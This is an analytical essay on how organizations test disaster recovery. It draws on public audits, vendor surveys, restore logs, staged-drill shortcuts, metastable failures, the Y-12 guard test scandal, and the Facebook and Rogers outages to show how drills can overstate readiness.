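The force duty officer had again become a bottleneck. He had declared Operation Plato, the plan for an attack by armed terrorists, without telling the other emergency services. Twenty-six minutes after the explosion, he was struggling with his roles and callers had difficulty reaching him. He told the Inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had deliberately withheld the declaration because he feared that the other services would then refuse to send people into the City Room. Saunders still found that he had too much to do. If the officer's account is right, a second person at his desk would have made him easier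 to reach but might not have changed his decision to withhold the declaration.

The Inquiry confirmed the wider pattern. Saunders heard of exercises in which things had gone wrong in ways similar to the night of the attack. He found that debriefs could have been more effective, and that the services did not always correct the shortcomings they identified. A 90-minute delay in getting rescuers to casualties was a significant finding, even though an inquiry has the advantage of hindsight and large exercises produce many findings that never matter again.

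Winchester Accord worked as a means of detection because it exposed serious faults a year in advance. The services still needed to fix those faults and then show that the fixes had worked, in another exercise that could have exposed the same faults. An after action report can record a problem and name someone to fix it, but the organization has no evidence that the fix works until people repeat the step that failed.

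Saunders asked for more practice and for "the right sort of practice". Among other things, he recommended that joint exercises include the control room that sends out fire engines and ordinary ambulance crews, not only specialist teams. Some changes had come sooner. The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service (GMFRS) lists a dedicated telephone line to the force duty officer and a shared radio channel that the control rooms test three times a day. In November 2017 the services also held an unannounced joint exercise to test the first stage of their response to a major terrorist attack.

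## How often organizations test recovery

Greater Manchester's control rooms can test a radio channel three times a day because the check is quick. Organizations test the recovery of computer systems far less often, but it is hard to establish how much less because most published figures come from companies that sell backup or recovery products. Those companies benefit if customers think they test too little. Public auditors' figures are a better place to start because auditors inspect an agency's records and have nothing to sell.

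### Public audits

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, expects its computer systems to undergo a recovery test every year. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), conducted by the contractor CLA for the VA's Office of Inspector General, reports that 43% of systems had not completed that test. High-impact systems, whose loss would do the most damage, are supposed to have a functional exercise every year, but 45% had none.

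These percentages could be wrong in either direction. CLA found that the department documented its tests inconsistently, so staff may have tested some systems without filing the result. But the department's inventory was also incomplete. It had assigned about 95% of its network to named systems, and many of the remaining devices were servers doing significant or critical work. Those servers probably don't appear in a count of untested systems.

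CLA also found that several real outages, on the network and in important applications, lasted longer than the recovery time objective. It found that staff did not consistently take backups or test restoring data from them.

The department's deputy secretary rejected all three resulting recommendations, two of which repeated advice from earlier audits. He argued that they understated the maturity of its arrangements and overlooked other safeguards that make long outages and failed recoveries less likely. CLA replied that the year's data did not support some of these claims. The safeguards may well reduce the need for recovery, but they provide little evidence that recovery would work.

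iTnews' *Big Vic govt agencies fail disaster recovery audit* describes an audit, now several years old, of the state police and four departments in Victoria, Australia. The Victorian Auditor-General's office found that 84 of the 222 systems supporting critical functions (38%) had no recovery plan, and that the agencies tested only some of their critical systems. iTnews' *NSW agencies fall short on disaster recovery* reports that in an audit of New South Wales agencies from about 2012, 82% had a formal recovery plan and 55% had tested theirs within the previous year. If only agencies with a formal plan tested one, about two-thirds of those with a plan had tested it that year.

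In a 2024 audit, the Australian National Audit Office judged that two federal agencies, Services Australia and the financial crime agency AUSTRAC, were not well placed to ensure recovery after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that AUSTRAC had no procedures for testing its backup systems. The agency said it did not test recovery of its complete systems, citing the size of its data holdings and its budget.

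Some auditors publish a grade instead of a count, and readers can't tell from the grade alone how many systems anyone has tried to restore. Ernst & Young rated information security at the US Department of Health and Human Services "Not Effective" for the sixth consecutive year, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance*. The department missed the required level in all six areas, including recovery.

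Private companies rarely publish such records, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys.

### Surveys

The most alarming recent figure, that 24% of organizations never test recovery, covers only the recovery of identity systems, which check who may log in to what. It comes from *The State of ITDR 2026* (2026) by Quest Software, which sells tools for protecting and restoring these systems. The company asked 650 people how often they practised their identity recovery plan, specifying "not just a tabletop exercise, but an actual test". Of these, 24% said every six months, 44% once a year, 8% every two years and 24% never.

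Some of the publicity omits the word "identity". Quest Software (2026) wrote in its press release that 24% "never test their plans at all", and the company wrote on its web page for the survey that 75% of organizations "undertest disaster recovery". A company that rehearses moving its database every quarter but has never restored its login system would count among the 24%.

The 75% also depends on Quest's choice of standard. The company treats a test every six months as the accepted minimum. VA requires only one a year, and 68% of the respondents test at least that often. Quest recruited them from its customers and from a user community around a conference it hosts. These people probably take identity recovery more seriously than most, so the share that never tests it may be higher elsewhere.

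In a 2025 survey by the research firm Forrester and the trade publication *Disaster Recovery Journal*, 40% of respondents said that they regularly fail over some or all of their work to another data centre and run live operations there at least once a year. Another 33% did not yet do this but intended to, and 27% did not intend to (Forrester, *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026*, 2026). To answer yes, an organization had to run real work at the standby site, although "some" could mean a single minor program.

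Only 33 people answered that question, so the 40% is about 13 people. Even if Forrester had chosen them at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%. But many respondents were Forrester clients or members of the journal's community, whom Forrester describes as more sophisticated than average. The analysis also excluded organizations without a recovery programme. Both facts suggest that the share among all organizations is lower than 40%.

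Test rates also depend on whether organizations without a plan are counted. IO+'s *Dutch organisations overestimate their digital resilience* (2026) reports a Dutch survey that the research firm Markteffect carried out for Worldstream, which sells IT services, but gives no sample size. Of the organizations surveyed, 52% had a business continuity plan, which describes how to keep essential work going in a crisis. Among those with a plan, 61% had tested it in the past twelve months and 10% had never tested it.

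About 32% of all the organizations surveyed had tested a continuity plan in the past year. About 5% had a plan they had never tested and 48% reported having no plan, so roughly 53% had never tested one. Yet 64% said they regularly test their backups and recovery processes. These answers can all be true, because an engineer can restore a file without a continuity plan. But someone citing this survey could give either 64% or 32% as the share of Dutch organizations that test recovery.

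The technology media company Foundry surveyed 301 IT decision-makers in six countries in November and December 2025, sponsored by Keepit, a Danish backup company. Keepit's *New Survey Highlights Gap Between Perceived AI Readiness and Tested Disaster Recovery* reports that 32% test their recovery plans monthly. Keepit presents this as low, but monthly is a strict standard. The announcement doesn't break down the other 68%, which could include both companies that test quarterly and companies that never test.

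In the same survey, 94% were confident that their recovery plan covered agentic AI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative), but 52% had doubts about this. If all 301 people answered both questions, at least 46% expressed both confidence and doubt. A likely explanation is that Keepit put people who were only fairly confident into both groups. Either way, the 94% is poor evidence of what the plans contain.

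### Records of actual restores

Keepit, which backs up data held in online services such as Microsoft 365, also logs every restore a customer makes. These logs don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Keepit (2026) published totals from them for 2025. In *Introducing the Keepit Annual Data Report 2026*, the company's chief technology officer, Østergaard (2026), argues that most of what the industry believes about recovery is based on what people say they do.

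Smith (2026) reports in *Keepit* that 72% of Keepit's small and medium-sized customers restored nothing in 2025, and about 78% ran no bulk restores, which recover many items at once. If both figures describe the same group, about four in five customers who restored anything ran at least one bulk restore.

The 72% of customers that restored nothing cannot have tested their Keepit backups that year by restoring from them, which makes this figure unusually solid evidence. For the other 28%, Keepit can see that a customer restored a folder, but not whether someone was testing the backup or had deleted the folder by accident. So at most 28% tested this way, and the true share may be much lower. Among all customers, 90% of restores were downloads of a single file, which looks more like everyday accidents than drills. Lagonsin (2026), in *Keepit*, notes that such restores may make administrators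 more familiar with the tools but do not prove that a business could handle a larger incident.

Keepit's logs cover only its own customers and the data they back up with it. A firm that restored nothing through Keepit may have tested recovery of its database with another product, or tested its Keepit backup the year before.

Keepit's most widely repeated finding is that customers test identity systems four times less often than productivity systems, such as email and documents. Campus Technology's *Survey* quotes two versions of the comparison: customers restore productivity applications four times as often, and for every four companies that run a yearly test on productivity data, only one tests its identity data. Because the first version counts restores and the second counts companies, neither figure can be inferred from the other.

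Ordinary accidents could also explain part of the gap. Employees presumably lose documents much more often than administrators lose login records, so a company that tested neither would still restore documents more often. The finding may be right, and it fits Quest's result that a quarter of respondents had never tested identity recovery. But restore logs alone aren't enough to establish that customers neglect identity tests in particular.

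Keepit's more reassuring claim that nine in ten enterprises "have validated bulk recovery" has a similar weakness. Østergaard says more cautiously that about nine in ten enterprise and commercial customers show signs of maturity strong enough to support larger-scale recovery. A company could complete a large restore while moving files to a new office and still not be ready for a disaster.

Keepit also checked whether customers tested more after the solar storms of May 2024, the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 and Microsoft's outages of October 2025. According to Campus Technology, it found no increase in restores in the days and weeks after any of these well-publicized events. Keepit suggests that either customers had lost no data or alarming news doesn't change their habits. The logs are consistent with either explanation, although customers who had lost nothing could still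 have run a trial restore in response to the news, and apparently few did.

### Confidence before and after an attack

Almost all survey respondents say their organizations are at least somewhat prepared. ASIS International's *Business Leaders Are Overconfident in Their Organizations' Readiness for Disruptions* describes a Harris Poll of more than 300 US business leaders, in which every respondent called their organization proactive about crisis planning and 93% admitted that it had missed warning signs. Because every respondent claimed to be proactive, that answer can't be used to tell prepared organizations from unprepared ones. Respondents to Forrester's survey were more modest, perhaps because they run recovery programmes themselves. Of 30 who answered, 37% felt very prepared to recover their data after losing a site, and 40% felt moderately prepared.

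The closest evidence on whether confident organizations recover well comes from Veeam, another backup company, whose figures deserve the same caution as Quest's and Keepit's. Veeam (2025) surveyed 1,300 organizations, 900 of which had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. Of the victims, 69% had believed they were prepared, and their confidence fell by "over 20%" after the attack.

Veeam's announcement doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a fifth of the original figure. The share who still felt they had been prepared was below 49% on the first reading and about 55% on the second. Ratings fell by 30% among chief information officers, who run IT as a whole, and by 15% among chief information security officers. Veeam concludes that the security chiefs had a clearer view beforehand. That is plausible, but they may also be less willing to admit that their own preparations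 failed.

Veeam surveyed the victims after their attacks, so they were probably recalling their earlier confidence, and the attack may have distorted their memory of it. A better study would record how organizations rate themselves, then return to those that had since been attacked.

Veeam reports that 98% of organizations in the 2025 survey had a ransomware playbook, but only 44% had included backup checks and how often to run them, and 30% had set out a chain of command. A manager could truthfully say that a plan existed without knowing whether it included backup checks.

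Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* surveyed more than 900 security leaders, 90% of whom were very or extremely confident that they could recover from a cyber incident within their recovery time objectives. Of those hit by ransomware, only 28% had recovered all of the affected data, and 44% had recovered less than three-quarters of it.

The gap between 90% and 28% is partly artificial. All respondents answered the question about confidence, but only ransomware victims reported how much data they recovered, and organizations with weak recovery may be overrepresented among the victims. The two figures also measure different things. The payroll company could restore its service within four hours and still have permanently lost a month of records. Veeam acknowledges in the full report that its outcome measures are not identical to performance against recovery time objectives.

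In 2025, Veeam reported that 10% of victims recovered more than 90% of their data. A year later, it reported that 28% recovered all of it. Recovery could have improved that much, but Veeam surveyed different groups and may have asked different questions, so the two surveys do not show a trend.

Veeam's interviews come closer to explaining how false assurance arises. The company reports that people often base their confidence on simply having tests and plans, even when business pressures limit how frequent or realistic the tests are. One interviewee, from a large American company, described a tabletop exercise that the board joined near the end. A director asked, "Wait, we don't have the ability to recover?" The company didn't, because its backup equipment was too old, and it has since invested in new storage. The board learned this from a discussion in which no files were restored. If its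 members had seen only a report that the exercise took place, they might have concluded that the company could recover.

### What counts as a test

Most of these figures combine efforts of very different sizes. The table shows whether three activities would count as a test under the wording behind each figure. "Possibly" means the wording leaves it open.

| Figure | A discussion | One restored file | A full restoration |
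|---|---|---|---|
| VA OIG: 57% of systems completed an annual test | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Quest Software: 76% have practised identity recovery | No | Possibly | Yes, for identity systems |
| Forrester: 40% run live operations at another site every year | No | No | Only at the other site |
| IO+: 61% of those with a continuity plan tested it within a year | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| IO+: 64% regularly test backups and recovery processes | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
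| Keepit: 28% of smaller customers restored something in 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

The payroll company could answer all these questions honestly and still be hard to classify. Its managers would tell Markteffect that they had tested their continuity plan within the year, because they held a tabletop exercise on ransomware. They might add that they regularly test their backups, since the backup software reports success every morning. They would tell Quest that they had never tested identity recovery, because they left the password server out of the Saturday drill. A log of restores would be empty, and Forrester would record a "no" because the western site produced one test payslip and did no live work.

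None of these audits, surveys or logs gives the share of organizations that have rebuilt a whole service from backups and run it under normal load.

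## Scripted drills: advance notice, clean shutdowns and light load

Suppose the payroll company staged its failover on a Saturday in May, while a rival with the same software, standby machines and printed list lost its main site without warning at month end. Both could truthfully tell a survey that they moved a whole service to their standby site last year, but the rival would have learned far more, because each condition that organizers arrange in advance can hide a particular fault.

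Most of the evidence on how organizations stage their failovers is testimony from practitioners and vendors rather than measurement. In *Disaster Recovery Test Faking*, Pepelnjak (2019) responds to a question from a network team whose colleagues were nervous about a full-scale test and wanted both data centres to share one local network. He describes how some teams then fake the test. During a maintenance window, they move a few running virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) to the other site and ignore whatever those machines depend on. A few minutes later, they carefully move the machines back and declare success.

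No Jitter, a trade publication, describes the same case, so it doesn't count as a second example. It states that the organization planned to keep its primary data centre online throughout, and warns that leaders who don't know this may have a false sense of security. Moving a running machine means copying its memory from the old site, which is impossible once that site has flooded. A broken recovery process would almost certainly pass such a test. The shared network also makes it easier for one fault to take down both sites, so preparing for the test can make a real disaster worse.

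Symantec's *Five Critical Recovery Flaws Your Last Disaster Recovery Test Missed* (2009) lists other shortcuts, including orderly shutdowns, servers that stay online during the test and applications that staff start but never use. Symantec was selling software to find the resulting faults, and it attributes its failure rate of "at least 60 percent" to unnamed analysts. The faults it describes are still plausible, and engineers can check for them on their own equipment.

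### From the first alarm to failback

Everyone knows that the drill starts at nine on Saturday, so nobody has to notice the failure, and the drill can't reveal that the alarm goes to an engineer who left in March. The preparation hides other faults. If an engineer finds on Wednesday that her western password has expired and renews it, the drill passes, and the company doesn't learn that these passwords expire every 90 days without anyone noticing. The organizers could keep this information by recording a fault for every repair people make between the announcement and the drill.

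A team that knows about a drill in advance will probably choose who works that day. If the two engineers who built the western site run the failover, the drill won't show whether anyone else understands the printed list, and the engineer on call on the night of a flood might be someone who joined in April.

According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), NASA psychologist Steve Casner worked with two airline pilots to measure how surprise affects pilots. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that they tested 18 pilots on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and followed the procedures less correctly when the event surprised them. The sample was small, and surprise may matter less in a recovery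 because an engineer on call usually has minutes where a pilot has seconds. But a company that has timed only expected failovers should probably allow extra time for surprise.

A scripted drill also shuts the database down in an orderly way, so it finishes or cancels every transaction and writes everything in its memory to disk. A power cut leaves some transactions half done, and the western database has to undo them before it can start. A drill can find a fault in that step only if it cuts the database off in the middle of writing.

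Disasters can also disable equipment at different times. Symantec describes a database spread over two groups of disks, each with its own connection to the standby site. If a fire cuts one connection several minutes before the other, the two halves of the standby copy date from different moments. At the payroll company, one half might list a salary as paid while the other has no payment instruction for it. Symantec warns that this would corrupt the copy beyond repair, so staff would have to restore a recent backup, which takes longer and loses more data. A drill that begins with an orderly shutdown stops both groups at the same time, so it passes without exposing this problem.

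If the primary site stays up during a drill, programs at the standby site may keep using it. In one of Symantec's examples, a standby server reads its files from a file server at the primary site. The test succeeds because the file server is on, and nobody notices the connection. A drill with the primary running also doesn't test whether the standby equipment can detect that the primary has failed.

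An anonymous reader's comment under Pepelnjak's article describes a test in which this equipment did have to decide. The reader switched off all the core network switches in the active data centre of a new installation. The network adapted quickly, but the paired firewalls could no longer determine which of them was active, and the storage system stopped serving data because too few of its members could communicate to establish a consistent state. Within minutes, staff could not reach any machines or the tool for managing them. Repairs took hours after the switches came back on.

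According to the commenter, nobody ever fixed the design. At the second attempt, staff carefully moved some machines to the standby site and left the firewalls out of the failover. Someone comparing only the two results would think recovery had improved.

How long the service stays at the standby matters too. A ten-minute run in the west can't reveal a disk that fills up after two days or a nightly backup job that exists only in the east. A flood would keep the payroll company in the west for days at least.

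Many staged drills also skip failback or perform it under easy conditions. *How to Test Disaster Recovery Before You Go Live*, by the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, recommends three separate tests of a new database, one of which is a planned failover without data loss. Passing it shows that the steps work while both sites are healthy, but doesn't show what happens to changes that had not reached the standby.

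Ozar's unplanned failover drill covers that gap. He runs heavy work on the primary so that the standby copy falls behind, then disables the primary's network ports. The team has to work out how much data the company will lose, agree on that loss with management and start the standby. Passing the drill doesn't show whether the company can return to its primary site.

That return is Ozar's last test, and he warns that it is much harder than it looks. The old primary may hold changes that the standby never received, while the standby holds all the changes made since the failover. The team may have to back up the old primary, document what was lost and even rebuild the machine. After the payroll company's flood, only the eastern disks hold the record of the last batch of salaries sent to the bank, and engineers who copy the western data over them erase it. A planned failover leaves no unmatched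 changes at either site, so failback after it is far easier.

Ozar thinks a team can run these tests only before the service goes live, because nobody wants to take down a live service repeatedly. If he is right, the results come from a system with no real customers.

### How load can prevent recovery

The Saturday drill had almost no customers either. Heavier traffic could stop the western site from recovering at all, rather than just slow it down. In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded after the original cause is gone because its own reaction to the overload keeps creating more work.

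Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, collected real cases and reproduced several kinds in the laboratory. Their presentation describes a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work on the same machines cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests wait too long, so customers' programs send them again, and these retries raise the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests keep timing out and each timeout causes another retry. With a normal load of 300, the same interference would not have overloaded the service.

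The researchers produced this loop in a real database with three copies. The customer program waited three seconds for an answer and then retried up to four times. They briefly cut the main server's processing power and then restored it:

| Requests per second | Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Recovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Yes |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | No |
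| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Yes |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Yes |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment for 500 seconds, and this one never recovered. With about 30% less traffic, the same cut did no lasting harm, so a drill at that level would have passed.

They also derive a load below which a service always recovers once the cause has gone:

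safe load = normal capacity / largest possible amplification

Amplification is the factor by which the service's own reactions multiply its work or reduce its capacity. If programs retry at most twice, each request can arrive at most three times, and the factor is three. Suppose the payroll company's western site can handle 900 requests a second and nothing else amplifies the load. The site is then certain to recover at loads below 300 requests a second. If the programs retried without limit, recovery would not be certain at any load. The Saturday drill might bring 50 requests a second and month end 700. At 700, recovery depends on how severe the disruption is and how long it lasts. A failover can be a severe disruption, because employers' programs keep retrying while the service is down and all reach the western site when it starts.

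An empty cache can have the same effect. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that can handle 300 requests a second supports a service handling 3,000, because the cache answers 90% of them. If the standby starts with an empty cache, as happened in one of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues studied, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late for the application to store them, so the cache stays empty. In Huang and colleagues' laboratory version, the service recovered from a completely emptied cache at low traffic, but at higher traffic a partial loss was enough to keep it down.

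Queues caused part of a long outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers repaired the original fault, in the addressing of a database service, by 2:25 a.m. Another system then had to regain contact with a very large number of physical servers. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which regained contact with all the servers by 5:28 a.m. AWS already tested the system at large scale and is now adding tests of this particular recovery.

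Overload may not fully explain metastable failures. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures arise when parts of a system each act to restore stability and disturb one another in the process. In a retry storm, the server wastes capacity answering retries for requests it has already served. Their analysis suggests that serving original requests before retries can prevent the failure. They also found a case in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, which observers could miss if they watched only response times.

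Huang and colleagues identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, 21 from public reports and one from inside Twitter. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable, and retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases. The researchers searched hundreds of reports and sometimes had to judge from incomplete descriptions, so the count is a poor guide to how common such failures are. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them rare but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. None of these figures shows how often metastable failures follow a failover.

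Even a drill at full load can't rule out these weaknesses. In the database experiment, a difference of one second or two percentage points of processing power determined whether the system recovered. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider it infeasible to find such weaknesses by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to try. They propose using mathematical models and simulations to narrow down the combinations before testing.

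### A security test at Y-12

An investigation of armed guards at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that organizers can make a test easier without changing the equipment or the load. The complex makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards faced simulated attackers in four live exercise scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

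The US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two participating guards had watched simulations of the attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. But the inspectors watched the simulations themselves and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

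The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards ready. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything and suggested that colleagues had mistaken ordinary training on the site's weakest points for a leak. However, an official of the guard company had acknowledged that extra guards had been used in the past.

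In 2012, a copy of another test turned up in a patrol vehicle at the site the day before guards were due to take it. Huotari (2012), in *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating, but questions testimony*, reports that investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but questioned the credibility of contractors who denied intending to.

These were security drills, so the comparison with recovery has limits. Guards who know which wall the attackers will choose have most of what they need to win, but knowing the date of a failover won't make a corrupted database start. In both fields, though, advance notice lets managers pick the best staff and keep extra people ready. The guard company also helped plan the tests it took, much as the engineers who run a failover often write its script.

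Two practices from Y-12 would suit recovery drills. After learning about the extra guards, the company there began recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise with people in those places. The payroll company could pick a moment at random and run the drill with whoever was on call then. It could also write down a predicted recovery time before each drill, based on tests of the separate parts, since the Y-12 manager had reason to suspect the result only because he had a prediction to compare it with.

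### The case for scripts

Realistic tests can cause the failures they are meant to find. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which engineers raised traffic to a peak on a busy day. Requests began to fail, and the success rate kept falling even after operators returned the load to its earlier level. It stayed below target until they restarted the service. No Jitter warns that tests can also overload systems nobody had identified as part of the test, and that the business may be down while engineers search for the cause.

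Another of Pepelnjak's readers defends testing in maintenance windows, asking why a team that is fairly certain something will break should risk revenue or reputation to find out what. Pepelnjak replies that he has nothing against such tests if everyone understands that a team unwilling to switch off the site at any time still has work to do.

Scripts also make drills comparable. If the payroll company follows the same list with the same staff in May and November, and the recovery time rises from 2 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours, something in the systems has probably changed. If the November drill were a surprise, with different staff and heavier traffic, the company couldn't tell which change had caused the delay.

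Beginners also need a script. Ozar writes down each step with screenshots so that anyone on the IT team could carry out a failover while he is on holiday. A new engineer will learn little from starting the western database for the first time at two in the morning with 400 employers waiting.

The payroll company could therefore keep its script and change one condition at a time. In one drill it might cut off a copy of the database mid-write, in the next use whoever is on call, and in a later one add simulated month-end traffic. If a drill then fails, the engineers will have a good idea of where to look.

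## Partial drills: the dependencies left out

Changing one condition at a time makes a drill harder, but only for the parts of the recovery that the drill includes. The payroll company could cut off its eastern database without warning, under month-end load and with whoever is on call, and still pass the drill because the password server in the same building stayed on.

The same few dependencies recur in large outages. One is the login system, which about a quarter of the respondents to Quest's survey had never practised recovering. Another is the domain name system (DNS), which translates machine names into the numerical addresses that networks use. Engineers also depend on a management network to reach the routers and servers they need to repair, and on badge readers to get into the building. Outside suppliers provide power, cables and expertise. The primary and the standby usually run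 the same software, so a failover does not remove a fault in it.

Organizers have sensible reasons for leaving these dependencies out of drills. Switching off the login system locks out the whole company, and a bank or telephone company may not want to take part. But a system that is disruptive to switch off because everything uses it is also one that a real recovery needs early. Such a system may fail so rarely that people forget it can. Meta (2022) reports that its engineers often treat DNS, a remote service, like a file on their own machine.

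### Circular dependencies

A circular dependency exists when the tool for repairing a system depends on that system working. Suppose the payroll company keeps its instructions for rebuilding the password server on an internal web page that staff have to log in to read. Both work every day, so nobody notices the problem, and a drill that leaves the server on can't reveal it.

Ordinary changes can create such a loop without anyone intending it. Meta found that permission checks had made some of its emergency tools depend on the servers behind its website, and that routine Python upgrades had made other recovery tools depend on obscure services. A list of the tools' dependencies could have been correct when engineers wrote it and out of date a year later.

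### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a recovery needs twelve dependencies, all of which must work. The drill includes nine, and each of those recovers 98% of the time. The chance that all nine recover is:

0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83

The drill therefore suggests that recovery works 83% of the time. If the three dependencies that nobody tested each recover 80% of the time, the chance for the whole chain is:

0.98⁹ × 0.80³ ≈ 0.43

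More work on the nine dependencies covered by the drill would help very little. Making them perfect would raise the chance of recovery only to 51%, whereas bringing each of the other three up to 98% would raise it to 78%. Engineers may still prefer to work on the nine because those are the ones they can measure in the drill.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the dependencies fail independently. If the three untested ones share a cause and always fail together, in 20% of cases, the chance that the whole chain works is 0.83 × 0.80, or about 67%. This is higher than 43% because the three failures always affect the same recoveries.

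The odds of recovery are much worse when a dependency can fail from the same cause as the disaster. The password server may work on 99% of ordinary days, but if it is in the room that floods, it and the whole chain have almost no chance of working afterward. The calculation should therefore use the chance that each dependency works given the disaster.

A backup also helps less when the same cause can disable both it and the primary system. If a company has two network links that each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If they always fail together, the second link adds nothing, and the company has a connection only 90% of the time.

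### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange data over a private worldwide network called the backbone. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*, published the next day, explains how Facebook lost that network and why restoring it took so long.

During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of Facebook's backbone. The command instead took down all the backbone's connections, cutting the data centres off from one another and from the internet. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

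DNS failed next. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries and advertise their own addresses so that the rest of the internet can reach them. If a site can't reach the data centres, its servers withdraw the advertisement, because the site usually has a bad connection. On 4 October every site lost contact with the data centres at once and withdrew its advertisement, so the DNS servers were still running but the rest of the internet couldn't reach them. A drill that disconnected only one site would have shown the rule working as intended.

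The engineers then couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate "out-of-band" network for emergencies was down too. They also lost many of the internal programs they used to investigate outages, because those programs needed DNS.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres, which it had deliberately made hard to enter for security. The routers and servers inside were hard to modify even by hand, for the same reason. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time, and only then could the engineers confirm the cause and restore the backbone. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022).

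Restoring the backbone created another danger. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and if all the traffic had returned at once, it could have overloaded anything from the electrical equipment to the caches. Facebook credits its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, with giving staff the experience to raise the load gradually. Services came back without another systemwide failure. But the company had never run a storm that simulated the loss of the global backbone.

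Both parts of this account are credible, though the praise for the drills comes from the company and nobody can know how the restart would have gone without them. The storm drills rehearsed something close to managing load after a large disconnection. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, had already described Facebook's system for draining traffic from failing data centres to healthy ones. That system needs somewhere else to send the traffic, and with the backbone gone there was nowhere. A live drill of that loss would have been very hard to hold for the same reason.

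Facebook considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event, and did not conclude that it should make its buildings easier to enter. That choice is defensible, but a company that makes it needs to know how much slower recovery would be, and a drill that lets engineers work remotely can't measure the delay.

### Starting with everything broken

Engineers usually look for a hidden dependency by removing one component and seeing what stops working. With thousands of services, they can't try every combination, and they can't remove a dependency they don't know about. Meta built a test system called BellJar that instead gives engineers machines on which almost everything beyond the basic operating system is broken. They then allow only the services they believe a recovery needs and follow their written recovery steps. If the recovery fails, their list of services or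 their steps are wrong.

Teams can run the test on each new version of their software before releasing it, so they can catch recently added dependencies. But each team lists only its own service's direct dependencies, so Meta has to combine the lists to find longer loops. The test also uses simulated machines and doesn't start a whole region at once.

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular dependency that got into Meta's live systems. A scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs across a data centre, needed a small database to work, but that database was by mistake one of the programs it managed. After a faulty update, the scheduler stopped the database and so disabled itself. Engineers couldn't undo the update in the normal way, because that required a working scheduler.

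The update had reached only one data centre, and staff moved users' traffic elsewhere. They then used BellJar's recovery tools to start a corrected scheduler by hand. Mapping dependencies had not prevented the loop, but the tools did not depend on the broken scheduler. Lopreiato and colleagues believe that the incident would have been substantially worse if Meta had not built and tested them beforehand. Because engineers rarely need the tools, the team now holds mandatory drills in using them.

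Larger drills exposed a related fault. For about ten years, Meta's storm drills had isolated regions from traffic but left their machines running. When threats to Europe's power supply made a shutdown likely in 2022, the company had never shut down a fully working region, according to Meta (2023). In the first version of the test, the program sending the shutdown signals reacted to its own signal and stopped before it had stopped everything else. The earlier isolation drills, though successful, couldn't have revealed this fault because none sent that signal to a whole region.

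Meta (2026) now cuts power to entire regions without preparing first. These drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and the company is still working towards running them in regions that are serving live user traffic.

### Rogers and its management network

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had a very similar problem nine months after Facebook's outage. On 8 July 2022, its staff deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of some routers. Routing information then flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls to 9-1-1, in an outage that lasted about 26 hours.

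Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, explains why the repair took so long. The management network ran over the core network that had failed, so remote staff couldn't use it. Rogers had not bought backup connections from another provider for its operations centre or other critical sites, so it had to send people to the routers. Staff also used Rogers's own phones and internet service to communicate, so the company had to deliver SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites.

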